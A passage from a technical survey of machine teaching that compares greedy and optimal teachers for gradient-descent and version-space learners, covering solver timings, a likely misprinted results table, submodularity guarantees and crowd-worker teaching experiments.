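In Regimes I to III the learner moves along a straight line, so the claim is obvious. Regime IV is harder because the teacher has many equally good inputs, and some of them lead out of the plane. But they all make the squared length of the weights grow at the same rate, so the arrival time depends only on the target's length. The teacher can also reach the same target without leaving the plane. With full-length inputs in the plane, it can turn the learner at least as sharply as it could on any path outside the plane. It does this until the learner points at the target, then moves the learner straight outwards, and the learner arrives at the same time as it would have on a path outside the plane.

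The theorem assumes that the teacher can point x in any direction, with the same length limit in every direction. A teacher who must choose from a fixed pool of inputs may have none in the right plane. The proof also covers only the continuous version of the problem. Lessard and colleagues use the same plane for learners that take finite steps, which is reasonable when η is small but goes beyond what they proved.

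### Two solvers

The third approach skips the optimality conditions and hands the whole path to a numerical optimiser. Lessard and colleagues built two versions.

The first, NLP (for nonlinear programming), works with the learner's actual steps. It fixes the number of steps T and uses the optimiser to find inputs x(0), …, x(T−1) within the length limit and weights w(1), …, w(T) that obey the update rule and end at w*. Any sequence that reaches the target will do, so the optimiser has nothing to minimise at this stage. NLP then repeats the search for other values of T until it finds the smallest one that works.

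NLP can use binary search to find the shortest sequence length T instead of trying every one. An input of zero leaves the weights unchanged, so a teacher who can reach the target in 100 steps can also do it in 101 by adding a blank example. This means that if 100 steps are too few, so are 99. Each test halves the range of possible lengths, so searching among 2,000 lengths takes about 11 tests.

The other solver, CNLP, works on the continuous version. It represents the path by its values at a fixed number of moments, usually 100, and minimises the total time t directly. The number of examples is then roughly t/η.

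Lessard and colleagues timed both on an ordinary laptop, with the target (1, 0) and R_x = R_y = 1.

| Start | NLP, η = 0.4 | NLP, η = 0.02 | NLP, η = 0.001 | CNLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 3 steps, 0.013 s | 75 steps, 0.14 s | 1,499 steps, 59 s | t = 1.52, 4.1 s |
| (0, 2.5) | 5 steps, 0.008 s | 76 steps, 0.11 s | 1,519 steps, 53 s | t = 1.53, 2.4 s |
| (−1.5, 0.5) | 6 steps, 0.012 s | 128 steps, 0.63 s | 2,570 steps, 310 s | t = 2.59, 2.1 s |

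NLP is faster when the learner takes large steps, but it slows down as η falls, because every extra step adds more unknowns. A sequence of 1,499 steps has about 6,000 unknowns, even after the reduction to two dimensions. CNLP's run time doesn't depend on η. For the start at (0, 1) and η = 0.001, its estimate is 1.52/0.001 = 1,520 steps, within two per cent of NLP's count. The estimate is less accurate for large steps. With η = 0.4, it is 3.8 steps, while NLP needs 3. On the same task with η = 0.01, NLP found a sequence of 151 steps, compared with 219 for the greedy teacher.

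In the NLP results, "optimal" means the shortest sequence the solver found, which may not be the shortest possible. The solver can fail to find a sequence of a given length even when one exists. The published numbers show some of this uncertainty. For the start at (0, 1) with η = 0.001, a plot in Lessard and colleagues gives 1,515 steps instead of 1,499. For the start at (0, 2.5) with η = 0.4, the plot gives 4 steps and the table gives 5. Differences of about one per cent on the long sequences hardly matter for a comparison with greedy teaching.

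CNLP produces a smooth curve of inputs over time, and Lessard and colleagues note that turning this curve into a list of separate examples isn't trivial. CNLP is more useful for estimating how many examples a task needs than for teaching.

### A path is not a policy

Both solvers produce a trajectory, a fixed list of examples for one starting point. The list doesn't adapt if the learner strays from the planned path. Lessard and colleagues warn that small numerical errors accumulate over the steps, so a learner given the list will not end up exactly where planned.

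How much this matters depends on the kind of error. For the least-squares learner, a mistake about the starting weights doesn't grow as long as η‖x‖² is at most 2, because two copies of the learner that receive the same examples never move farther apart. A mistake about the learning rate can do more damage because it affects every step. A simple case is a learner with one weight, starting at 0, and a plan that shows it the example (1, 1) 69 times.

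| Actual learner | Weight after 69 examples |
|---|---|
| As planned: start 0, η = 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Wrong start: start 0.1, η = 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Wrong learning rate: start 0, η = 0.02 | 0.75 |

Half of the error in the starting weight is gone by the end. The wrong learning rate leaves the learner 50 per cent above its target.

A policy would correct such errors, as long as the teacher can observe the learner's weights during teaching. Solving the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation gives a policy directly but takes a lot of computation. Lessard and colleagues suggest computing a path with CNLP and then using feedback to keep the learner close to it, as engineers have done with small autonomous race cars, but they leave this for future work.

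### Extending the method to neural networks

A neural network doesn't reduce to a plane in this way, and Pontryagin's conditions are impractical with many weights and hard to extend to systems with random inputs. Physicists have got around both problems for certain small networks by tracking a few summary numbers instead of the weights, such as the lengths of the weight vectors and how well they line up with the target. When the inputs are random and have a very large number of dimensions, the fluctuations average out and the summary numbers follow smooth, predictable curves.

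The drawback is that the teacher can choose only a type of example, and the individual example is then drawn at random. The goal is also different, because the teacher tries to minimise the final error within a fixed training time, whereas Lessard and colleagues fix the target and minimise the time.

*Optimal Protocols for Continual Learning via Statistical Physics and Control Theory* (Mori, Sarao Mannelli and Mignacco, 2024) uses this approach to study forgetting. The network has two layers and two hidden units, and twelve summary numbers describe its progress on two tasks. It first learns one task almost perfectly. It then has a limited time to learn the other without forgetting the first, and the teacher decides which task each new example comes from.

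The best schedule they found shows only the new task until the errors on the two tasks are about equal, then mixes the two. Shuffling the whole schedule, with the same proportion of old examples, made the final error worse, while shuffling only the mixed phase made little difference. Most of the benefit therefore comes from switching at the right time, which a teacher can do by monitoring the two errors, without solving any equations.

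This simple rule also did best overall for a two-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. But when the network had to learn both tasks from scratch, the optimised order was only marginally better than a random mix.

Mignacco and Mori (2025), in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, applied the same idea to curricula. Their learner classifies inputs in which only some features are relevant. Easy examples have no noise in the irrelevant features, and hard examples have a lot. Half of the examples are easy and half are hard, and the teacher chooses their order.

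To find it, they use a method called a forward–backward sweep:

1. Guess a schedule and run the learning equations forward to the end.
2. Run the co-state equations backward from the end.
3. Move the schedule a small way towards the one that Pontryagin's conditions prefer, and repeat.

The shooting method has to guess the co-state at the start. Here the teacher wants a low final error rather than one exact model, so the co-state at the end must equal the slope of that error. Mignacco and Mori report that the sweep usually converges within a few hundred to a few thousand rounds.

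With a constant learning rate and no penalty on large weights, the best order was easy, then hard, then easy again. Hard-to-easy did more to align the learner with the features that matter, while easy-to-hard did more to keep the irrelevant weights small, and easy-hard-easy balanced these two aims. With a strong penalty on large weights, hard-to-easy was best. When the teacher could also vary the learning rate, easy-to-hard was best in every case tested, with a sharp drop in the rate at the switch. This may help explain why studies of curricula disagree, since they don't all use the same learning-rate schedule.

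They also tested the easy-hard-easy order on a deeper image classifier, using CIFAR-10 photographs with a noisy or blank panel beside each one. This order beat both easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy. The result supports the general shape of the schedule, but they did not compute the optimal one for that network. They say it isn't clear which summary numbers to use for the most advanced models.

Planning can also help when nobody knows the target. *Towards optimal selection schedules for online active learning* (Cui, Mignacco and Mori, 2026) studies a linear classifier that sees a stream of unlabelled inputs and must decide which labels to request. This is active learning rather than teaching, but it allows a clean comparison between a rule that looks one step ahead and a schedule planned over the whole run. The schedule sets how close to the decision boundary an input must be for the learner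 to request its label. Two summary numbers describe the learner, and the optimiser adjusts the schedule by following the slope of the final result.

With a fixed budget of labels, the one-step rule requested too many early on and ran out before the end. The planned schedule was more selective from the start and reached a lower final error, especially when the budget was small. In a second version of the problem, each wrong prediction adds 1 to the total loss and each label adds Δ. An untrained learner that guesses at random loses only ½ on average, so if Δ is above ½, the one-step rule never requests a label and the learner never learns anything. A planned schedule can include labels that increase the loss at first, because each label also prevents later mistakes. Cui and colleagues kept Δ below ½ in their experiments and found that the advantage of planning grew as Δ increased. They can't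 guarantee that their schedules are the best possible, since this problem isn't convex either.

### Learners that act, and brute-force search

A reinforcement learner learns from rewards for its own actions, so a teacher who sets the rewards still doesn't choose everything the learner experiences. *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning* contrasts this with gradient descent, where the teacher's data fully determine each update.

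*Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020) looks for a policy, because a fixed list of rewards would be of little use when the teacher can't be sure which action will come next. The learner uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of how good each action seems in each situation. The teacher sees this table along with the learner's latest action and its result, and responds with a reward. Finding the best response is itself a reinforcement-learning problem, which the study solves approximately with TD3, a standard algorithm that trains neural networks by trial and error. The result plays the same role as a solution of the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, but it isn't guaranteed to be optimal.

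Hill climbing, a much cruder method, is also practical for short sequences. It makes small changes to a sequence and keeps those that help. *Learning to Read through Machine Teaching* (2020) describes earlier work that used it to find 60-example sequences for teaching a neural network to recognise drawings and other representations of molecules. The network learned better from these sequences than from ones designed by human teachers. Hill climbing needs no equations for the learner, only the ability to train it repeatedly, but it can stop at a sequence that no small change improves even though a very different one would be better.

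## How much does greedy teaching lose, and why?

Lessard and colleagues tested the greedy teacher on seven tasks, and it needed between 1.2 and 31 times as many examples as the shortest sequence they could find. In all seven, the learner fits least squares by gradient descent with η = 0.01, and the teacher can construct any example with ‖x‖ ≤ 1 and |y| ≤ 1.

They also tried a second simple rule, called "straight". At each step, this teacher uses only inputs that point along the line from the learner's weights to the target. It picks the length and label that take the learner as far along that line as the limits allow. Each step never reduces the distance to the target by more than a greedy step would, and often reduces it by less.

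Three of the tasks share the target (1, 0).

| Start | Distance to target | Optimal | Straight | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1.41 | 151 | 172 | 219 |
| (0, 2.5) | 2.69 | 153 | 166 | 241 |
| (−1.5, 0.5) | 2.55 | 259 | 305 | 310 |

The greedy teacher used 45, 58 and 20 per cent more examples than the optimal sequence. But Lessard and colleagues note that it takes little computation and is easy to apply to other learners.

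Distance is a poor guide to the number of examples a task needs. A learner at (0, 2.5) is nearly twice as far from the target as one at (0, 1), but the best teacher needs only two more examples. A learner at (−1.5, 0.5) is slightly closer than the one at (0, 2.5) but needs about 100 more examples. The greedy teacher chooses each example to minimise distance rather than the number of examples still needed.

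### Length is quick to lose and slow to regain

The length of the weight vector, ‖w‖, matters most here. A short calculation, not in the paper, gives a limit on how fast it can grow.

Let s = w·x be the learner's prediction and u = y − s the amount by which the label exceeds it. One step changes the weights by ηux, so the squared length changes by

2ηus + η²u²‖x‖²

Replacing s with y − u and using ‖x‖ ≤ 1, this is at most

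2ηuy − η(2 − η)u²

This is largest when u = y/(2 − η), where it equals ηy²/(2 − η). Since |y| is at most 1, no example can raise the squared length by more than

η/(2 − η)

With η = 0.01, this is 1/199, or about 0.005 per step. It is the finite-step version of the growth rate that Lessard and colleagues derive for the continuous problem.

The teacher can shrink w much faster than lengthen it. If the teacher shows a full-length input pointing opposite to w, with the label 1, ‖w‖ falls by η(1 + ‖w‖). The squared length drops by about 0.04 when ‖w‖ starts at 1, which takes at least eight steps to regain, and by 5.4 when ‖w‖ starts at 16, which takes more than a thousand.

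A teacher should therefore avoid making the weights shorter than the target, because it then has to lengthen them again. The greedy teacher makes them too short whenever doing so reduces the distance to the target a little faster.

The first step of the (0, 1) task shows the trade-off. The greedy teacher picks an input 60 degrees below the horizontal, while the straight teacher picks one 45 degrees below it.

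| First step from (0, 1) | Squared distance afterwards | Squared length afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.949 | 0.968 |
| Straight | 1.952 | 0.976 |

Greedy teaching leaves the learner 0.003 closer to the target but 0.008 shorter in length. The target has length 1, so the learner has to regain the lost length, and making up the extra 0.008 alone takes at least 1.6 steps.

If the teacher follows the greedy rule in small steps, the learner reaches the horizontal axis at about (0.68, 0) after roughly 110 examples. Its squared length is then 0.46, and raising it to 1 takes another 107 or so. This accounts for the 219 steps that Lessard and colleagues report. The greedy teacher therefore uses almost half of its steps to move the learner the last third of a unit.

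A much simpler plan does better. If the teacher always shows a full-length input at right angles to w, with the label 1, the learner predicts 0 and w moves sideways by 0.01. The length of w hardly changes, so w travels around the unit circle. It covers a quarter of the circle, a distance of π/2, in about 157 steps. The optimal sequence is only slightly shorter, at 151 steps.

The learner on the circle stays farther from the target than the greedy teacher's learner for most of the way, until about step 130, but it reaches the target about 60 steps earlier.

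The third task shows when greedy loses less. The line from (−1.5, 0.5) to (1, 0) passes within 0.2 of the origin, so the straight teacher, like greedy, has to build up almost the target's full length. It therefore finishes only five steps ahead of greedy. Going around the origin also takes the optimal teacher a long time, because the learner starts nearly opposite the target.

### Reachable sets

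Lessard and colleagues explain the loss with pictures of reachable sets. The reachable set of w contains every point the learner can reach from w after a single allowed example. These sets are lopsided, and w usually lies close to one edge. They call the direction towards that edge the compressed direction. Distance would be a good measure of the work left to do if the sets were discs centred on w, because the learner could then move equally far in every direction.

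For this learner, the compressed direction points straight away from the origin. At distance r from the origin, with r at least ½, the learner can move outwards by at most η/(4r) in one step, but inwards by as much as η(1 + r).

| Length r | Farthest outwards | Farthest inwards | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.02 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.00125 | 0.03 | 24 |
| 4 | 0.0006 | 0.05 | 80 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.09 | 288 |

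This is the growth limit in another form. Moving outwards by η/(4r) raises the squared length by about 2r times that amount, or η/2, so the squared length keeps rising at the same rate even though the outward steps get shorter as the weights get longer.

Lessard and colleagues drew the sets along the two paths for a task where greedy needs 21 steps and the optimal sequence needs 14, using a learner with η = 0.1 to keep the pictures readable. The greedy learner approaches the target quickly at first, but then reaches the axis between the origin and the target. From there it can only move forward in the compressed direction, so its steps become short. The straight teacher often does better because its path generally stays off this axis until the end.

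On the task that starts at (−1.5, 0.5), both simple rules use shorter and shorter inputs as they push the learner outwards. The optimal teacher uses inputs of the maximum length throughout, bringing the learner in from the side, where long inputs still work well.

### The larger tasks, and a likely misprint

Lessard and colleagues also claim that greedy and straight can be arbitrarily worse than optimal. Their evidence is a set of four tasks in which both the start and the target move farther from the origin. As printed, each task goes from (0, a) to (2a, 0), with these results:

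| a | Printed start | Printed target | Optimal | Straight | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | 148 | 161 | 233 |
| 2 | (0, 2) | (4, 0) | 221 | 330 | 721 |
| 4 | (0, 4) | (8, 0) | 292 | 867 | 2,667 |
| 8 | (0, 8) | (16, 0) | 346 | 2,849 | 10,581 |

These tasks can't be completed in the reported number of steps. Going from (0, a) to (2a, 0) raises the squared length from a² to 4a². Each step can raise it by at most 1/199, so the task takes at least 597a² steps. The first task would need at least 597 steps, but the reported count is 148. The last would need at least 38,208, but the reported count is 346. The paper's text describes the tasks as going from (a, 0) to (0, 2a), which also doubles the length, so the same minimum applies.

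The numbers fit if the start and target are swapped, so that the learner goes from (0, 2a) to (a, 0) and its distance from the origin halves. The straight teacher is a good test because the time it takes can be worked out by hand when the steps are small.

Let s now be the part of w that lies along the direction of travel. It starts at −4a/√5 and ends at a/√5. The motion has two phases:

1. While s is below ½, the best input has length 1, and s grows at the rate 1 − s. Reaching ½ takes ln(2(1 + 4a/√5)) units of time.
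2. Above ½, the best input has length 1/(2s), and s grows at the rate 1/(4s). Getting from ½ to a/√5 takes 2(a²/5 − 1/4).

For a = 2, 4 and 8, the total time is therefore

ln(2(1 + 4a/√5)) + 2(a²/5 − 1/4)

When a = 1, the learner arrives before s reaches ½, and the time is ln((1 + 4/√5)/(1 − 1/√5)). Dividing this time by η = 0.01 gives the number of steps.

| a | Start and target after the exchange | Straight, calculated | Straight, printed |
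|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 2) to (1, 0) | 162 | 161 |
| 2 | (0, 4) to (2, 0) | 331 | 330 |
| 4 | (0, 8) to (4, 0) | 869 | 867 |
| 8 | (0, 16) to (8, 0) | 2,852 | 2,849 |

All four agree to within one per cent. The same method gives 173, 166 and 306 steps for the three tasks with target (1, 0), where the paper reports 172, 166 and 305. The table therefore very likely has its start and target columns swapped, but the step counts themselves seem correct.

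The exchange also changes what the table means. As printed, it seems to show that greedy teaching has difficulty reaching targets farther out than the learner. In the corrected version, the learner starts at twice the target length, but the greedy teacher first makes it far too short and then spends thousands of steps lengthening it.

### How far greedy overshoots

When the weight vector w is long, the learner's predictions are much larger than any allowed label, so the label has little effect. The greedy teacher's best input then bisects the angle between w and the gap w − w*. A small step along this bisector shortens both vectors by the same amount, so w gets one unit shorter for every unit it moves closer to w*.

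In the exchanged tasks, the learner starts with length 2a and a gap of 2.236a. Both shrink by the same amount, so their difference stays at 0.236a, until the learner lies on the line between the origin and the target. There, length and gap add up to a, so the learner has length 0.382a and a gap of 0.618a. To reach the target, it then has to raise its squared length by 0.854a², which takes about 170a² steps.

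For a = 2, 4 and 8, this gives 680, 2,720 and 10,880 steps, within six per cent of the printed greedy counts. The estimate ignores the steps before the learner reaches the line, which lowers it, and the small outward push from the labels, which raises it.

The straight teacher makes the same mistake to a lesser degree. Its path gets no closer to the origin than 0.894a, so it has to regain only 0.2a² of squared length, which takes about 40a² steps. A good teacher keeps the length at or above a.

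The best possible path for large a is a spiral. If the teacher shows full-length inputs at an angle θ to the line through w and the origin, the logarithm of the length falls at the rate cos²θ, and the direction of w turns at the rate sin θ cos θ. The teacher has to halve the length, which means lowering its logarithm by ln 2, and turn the weights through a right angle, π/2. A constant angle does this fastest, because alternating between angles gives less combined progress per step. The two requirements fix the angle at about 66 degrees and the time at

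ln 2 + π²/(4 ln 2) = 4.25

This is about 425 steps at η = 0.01, and it doesn't depend on a. The optimal counts in the table rise towards this level but stay below it, because the labels still speed up the learner noticeably at a = 8.

Lessard and colleagues write that the ratios between the simple rules and the optimum grow exponentially. The ratio of greedy to optimal rises from 1.6 to 3.3, 9.1 and 30.6, which is close to exponential in the row number. But a doubles from each row to the next, so the ratio grows roughly as a². For large a, the greedy count nearly quadruples with each doubling, while the optimum levels off. The claim that greedy can be arbitrarily worse still holds, because a² has no upper limit.

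### Why the guarantees don't prevent this

Greedy teaching comes with two guarantees, and both are compatible with these results.

The monotonicity theorem of Liu and colleagues doesn't apply here because the limit on labels violates its condition. When the target is (1, 0), learners at (0.5, 0) and (1.5, 0) are equally far from it, but in one step the teacher can move the first only 0.005 closer and the second 0.025 closer.

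Exponential teachability, the log(1/ε) bound, assumes that in regression the teacher can use any label. In the exchanged task with a = 8, the target (8, 0) gives the input (1, 0) a label of 8, but the experiment allows labels only up to 1. Without that limit, even a teacher that gave only true labels could remove one per cent of the gap per step and bring the learner within 0.01 of the target in about 745 steps.

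The proof can still work when labels are limited, but its constant gets much worse. For a = 8, the teacher can always choose x = (w − w*)/32 with the label −1. The product γβ in the theorem's condition is then at least 1/64, and the theorem allows up to about 48,000 examples for an accuracy of 0.01, well above the 10,581 that greedy uses. The theorem describes how the number of examples grows as ε shrinks on a fixed task, while the table shows how it grows across tasks.

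### Looking more than one step ahead

In their later paper on label synthesis, Liu and colleagues acknowledge these results and call the one-step policy "by no means optimal". They propose training a teacher to minimise the distance after v steps instead of one. They simulate v updates of the learner, calculate how the final distance depends on the teacher's parameters, and adjust those parameters to reduce it. This takes a lot of computing resources when v is large because the calculation has to keep track of every simulated step.

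A short horizon probably wouldn't help much on the tasks above. On the first, a teacher choosing between the greedy path and the path around the circle would have to look about 130 steps ahead before the second looked better.

Liu and colleagues also suggest reinforcement learning, with the negative distance to the target as the reward after each step. This takes the whole run into account, but it has a similar weakness, because summing the distances favours getting the learner close to the target early, which is not the same as reaching the target soonest.

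A teacher can avoid some of greedy's losses without computing the full optimal solution. The straight rule needs only a simple formula at each step, and it beat greedy on all seven tasks. The objection that the optimal-control approach can't produce a practical teaching policy is fair for the two solvers, but not for the straight rule.

### Would other learners show the same loss?

These tasks show that no fixed factor bounds how much greedy teaching can lose across all targets and all limits on the examples. The result also extends beyond learners with two weights, because a learner with thousands of weights can follow the same paths in a plane, as long as the teacher can construct inputs in any direction.

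The tasks are less useful for predicting how much greedy teaching loses in practice. Dividing all the weights and labels by a leaves the least-squares update rule unchanged, so the four larger tasks are equivalent to a single task, from (0, 2) to (1, 0), with a maximum label of 1, ½, ¼ or ⅛. The 31-fold loss occurs when the maximum label is an eighth of what the target would predict for a full-length input. When the allowed labels included all the target's predictions, as in the first row and the three tasks with target (1, 0), greedy took between 20 and 58 per cent more steps than the optimum. These figures come from only four tasks, which Lessard and colleagues did not choose as a representative sample.

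The experiments also do not cover a teacher who must choose from a fixed pool of labelled examples. An attacker who chooses greedily under tight limits may face the same kind of loss. If so, a test using a greedy attack would understate the danger.

There is some evidence of a similar gap in small neural networks. In *Globally Optimal On-line Learning Rules*, Rattray and Saad studied a soft committee machine, a two-layer network that adds up the outputs of its hidden units. They optimised the network's update rule, not the examples it receives. They found that the rule giving the largest total fall in error on new inputs over the whole of training can significantly outperform the rule giving the fastest immediate fall. Their *Globally optimal on-line learning rules for multi-layer neural networks* gives a simple example in which the short-sighted rule may do poorly by comparison. Mignacco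 and Mori point out that optimising each step of a training schedule separately can be much better than keeping the settings constant, but doesn't guarantee the best final result. These results don't show that the networks lose time for the same reason as the least-squares learner.

Logistic regression is similar enough to least squares to compare directly. With labels of +1 and −1, one step moves the weights by ηp times the input or its negative, where p is the probability that the learner gives to the wrong label. To lengthen the weights, the teacher has to show examples the learner tends to get right, so p is small and the steps are short. To shorten them, it shows examples the learner gets wrong, so p is large. At length 1, one step can move the weights 2.7 times as far inwards as outwards, compared with 8 times for least squares. At length 8, the ratios are about 29 for logistic regression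 and 288 for least squares.

The compressed direction is therefore still there, but the compression is less severe. This learner also differs from least squares when a is large. Since p can't exceed 1, its weights never shrink by more than η per step, so halving a length of 2a takes at least a/η steps even with the best teacher. The optimal number of steps therefore can't level off as a grows, whereas for least squares it does, so the a² growth in greedy's relative loss doesn't necessarily carry over.

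## When is a greedy teacher provably close to the best?

A greedy teacher comes provably close to the best one when examples have diminishing returns, so that each example adds less the more the teacher has already shown. The technical name for this condition is submodularity. Write f(S) for the learner's progress after a set S of examples. Then f is submodular if

f(S ∪ {x}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {x}) − f(T)

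whenever T contains all of S and x is an example outside T. The left side is what x adds to the smaller set, and the right side is what it adds to the larger one.

The learner of classical teaching theory meets this condition, but the least-squares learner doesn't, and greedy teaching used up to 31 times as many examples on it as the best known sequence.

### Teaching as set cover

That learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is the target, and crosses off every hypothesis that gets an example wrong. The hypotheses still on the list form its version space. To ensure that the learner ends up with the target, the teacher has to rule out every wrong hypothesis with at least one example. Doing this with the fewest examples is the set-cover problem, which is NP-hard and involves covering a collection of items with as few of the available sets as possible.

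Suppose there are six wrong hypotheses and three examples.

| Example | Hypotheses it rules out | Number removed if shown first | Number removed after C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 5 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2, 4, 6 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 0 |

The greedy teacher starts with C, which removes the most hypotheses. Hypotheses 5 and 6 are left, and no single example removes both, so the teacher has to show A and B as well. It uses three examples, although A and B alone would have been enough.

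The last two columns show the diminishing returns. A removes three hypotheses at the start but only one after C, because C has already removed 1 and 3. Since a removed hypothesis never returns to the list, using an example later can't make it remove more hypotheses.

### What diminishing returns guarantee

Suppose the best teacher needs k examples, and r wrong hypotheses are still on the list. Those k examples together rule out all r, so at least one of them rules out r/k or more. The greedy teacher picks an example at least as good as that one. If there were m wrong hypotheses at the start, the number left after ℓ greedy steps is therefore at most

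m(1 − 1/k)^ℓ ≤ m·e^(−ℓ/k)

Once ℓ exceeds k ln m, this drops below 1, so no wrong hypotheses are left. The greedy teacher therefore needs at most about 1 + ln m times as many examples as the best teacher. The factor is 2.8 for six wrong hypotheses and 14.8 for a million. The argument assumes that the labels are correct, that the learner never brings back a hypothesis it has ruled out, and that the available examples can rule out every wrong one.

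The greedy teacher can fall further short of the best than it did in the small case. Suppose there are 2,046 wrong hypotheses and two good examples that each rule out a different half, 1,023 each. There are also ten decoy examples. The first rules out 512 hypotheses from each half, the second rules out 256 of the remaining 511 in each half, and so on down to the tenth, which rules out one from each. At every step, the next decoy removes one more hypothesis than either good example would, so the greedy teacher shows all ten decoys when the two good examples would be enough. *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* (Chen, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes the logarithmic factor as the best guarantee for any algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

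The other guarantee is for a teacher with a fixed budget of k examples. If f is submodular and nonnegative, and never falls when the teacher adds an example, then ℓ greedy choices achieve at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/k) of the most progress possible with k examples. With ℓ = k, this fraction is 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent. With ℓ = 2k, it is 86 per cent. In the small case, two greedy choices remove five of the six wrong hypotheses, or 83 per cent. The learner is still unsure of the target, which is consistent with the guarantee because it only covers the amount of progress.

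### Crowd workers who change their minds

People don't always abandon a rule for good after one counterexample. Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014), in *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, looked at how to train paid online workers to label images. In their model, a worker keeps her current hypothesis as long as it labels each example correctly. After a mistake she draws a new hypothesis at random. The chance of drawing h is proportional to its weight Q(h), which starts at its prior probability P₀(h). Each example that h gets wrong multiplies this weight by

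1/(1 + e^(α|h(x)|))

where |h(x)| is how confident h is in its wrong label, and α sets how strongly the worker reacts to errors. As α grows without limit, the factor goes to zero and the worker crosses off hypotheses as in set cover.

Each further mistake still removes less weight than the one before. If the factor is 0.3, the first mistake cuts a weight of 1 by 0.7 and the second by only 0.21. Singla and colleagues add up the weight that the wrong hypotheses lose, counting each one in proportion to its error rate, and prove that this total is submodular. Their algorithm, STRICT, maximises it greedily.

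They prove that STRICT brings the worker's expected error down to ε within

OPT(P₀(h*)ε/2) · ln(1/(P₀(h*)ε))

examples, where h* is the target and OPT(δ) is the smallest number of examples that achieves an error of δ. The comparison is with a teacher that has a much stricter goal. With 100 equally likely hypotheses and ε = 0.1, STRICT needs at most 6.9 times as many examples as the best teacher would need to reach an error of 0.0005.

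For linear classifiers they also give an absolute limit of 8 ln²(2/ε) examples, which is about 72 for an error of 10 per cent. This limit requires a large pool, because the boundaries of the hypotheses divide the input space into regions and every region must contain at least that many examples. The formula doesn't include the number of hypotheses, but a count in their proof grows with its logarithm, so the limit makes sense only if the prior is fixed.

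STRICT was tested with 1,600 workers on three tasks: telling apart two invented insect species, separating butterflies from moths, and spotting an endangered woodpecker among two common kinds. The workers practised with feedback and then labelled 10 or 16 new images without it. On all three tasks, workers trained with STRICT did better than untrained workers (p ≤ 0.01).

The advantage over other training was less certain. On the insects, STRICT beat both random examples and a set-cover teacher (p = 0.05 for each). On the woodpeckers, it beat set cover (p = 0.002), but the evidence against random examples was weaker (p = 0.07). Singla and colleagues report no such test for the butterflies.

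STRICT and the set-cover teacher are both greedy and differ only in how they model the learner. The set-cover teacher started with hard examples, on the assumption that workers would draw every possible conclusion from them, while STRICT started with easy ones. A guarantee for greedy teaching is of little use if the real learner doesn't behave like the modeled one.

### Does it help to watch the learner?

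A version-space learner may keep many hypotheses, but it acts on one at a time. Chen and colleagues compare an adaptive teacher, who sees the learner's current hypothesis before choosing each example, with a teacher who must choose all the examples in advance.

Observing the learner's current hypothesis doesn't help the teacher if the learner's preferences among the surviving hypotheses never change. If the learner has no preferences, the teacher has to rule out every wrong hypothesis. If the learner has a fixed ranking, the teacher has to rule out only those ranked level with the target or above it. Neither task depends on the learner's current hypothesis, and in both cases greedy teaching stays within a logarithmic factor of the best.

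Watching the learner can help the teacher if the learner prefers hypotheses close to its current one and sometimes has several tied for first choice. Without ties, the teacher could predict which hypothesis the learner would pick each time. Watching also adds nothing when the learner uses gradient descent and the teacher knows the starting weights and the update rule exactly, because the teacher can predict every update.

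In one case, each hypothesis is one or two rectangles on a grid, and each example shows whether a cell is inside the target. If the learner's initial rectangles contain n cells, the best fixed list can be longer than the best adaptive lesson by a factor that grows at least as fast as n/log n.

A greedy teacher for this kind of learner can count the surviving hypotheses that the learner likes at least as much as the target, and choose the example that reduces this count most. If the count starts at D, Chen and colleagues prove that the teacher needs at most 2(log D + 1) times as many examples as the best adaptive teacher, under two conditions:

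- There are no shortcuts. If the learner ranks hypothesis i ahead of j, and j ahead of the target, it must still rank j ahead of the target after moving to i.
- The teacher can make fine adjustments. If some example rules out a set of hypotheses, then for every subset there must be an example that rules out exactly that subset.

The second condition is demanding. An example that rules out ten hypotheses has 1,024 such subsets.

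When the conditions fail, greedy teaching may do badly, and Chen and colleagues suggest using intermediate targets instead. To move a learner from two rectangles to one, their teacher first gets the learner to drop the extra rectangle and then to adjust the other. This method beat greedy set cover by a wide margin on simulated learners. It also beat set cover in a test with 200 people, though set cover did nearly as well when the target had two rectangles.

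In a separate test with 215 people, those who had drawn two rectangles stayed with two 89 per cent of the time when one would also have fitted the new cells. This supports the idea that people prefer small changes, although the interface may have encouraged such changes by letting people drag their old rectangles.

### Choosing the learner's preferences

The results so far compare teachers for a given learner. *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* (Mansouri, Chen and colleagues, 2019) instead studies how few examples the best teacher needs if someone can also design the learner's preferences. If those preferences can depend on both the current hypothesis and the version space, d examples are enough, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. The best known upper bounds for batch teaching grow as d².

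The learner in this construction keeps its hypothesis until an example contradicts it. The teacher always shows a contradicting example, which moves the learner to a smaller group of hypotheses whose VC dimension is at least one lower. After at most d examples, only the target is left.

They illustrate the differences with a class of ten hypotheses on five inputs. Teaching any of them takes up to three examples if the learner has no preferences or a fixed ranking, and up to two if the ranking can depend on the version space. If it can also depend on the current hypothesis, one example is enough. Five inputs with two possible labels give ten labelled examples, and in their solution each one teaches a different hypothesis.

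That looks a lot like the secret code that Goldman and Kearns wanted to rule out. Mansouri and colleagues exclude some codes by requiring a learner with a single most preferred hypothesis to keep it as long as new examples agree with it. They leave open whether this is the right definition of fair sequential teaching. The work is purely theoretical and doesn't show that any existing learner can learn from so few examples.

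### Learners that forget

A teacher must repeat material for a forgetful learner, and the timing of each repetition matters. *Teaching Multiple Concepts to a Forgetful Learner* (Hunziker, Chen and colleagues, 2018) studies a teacher who shows flashcards for several concepts, such as German words, and wants high average recall over the whole session. The greedy teacher shows the card with the largest expected gain in recall, including gains in later steps.

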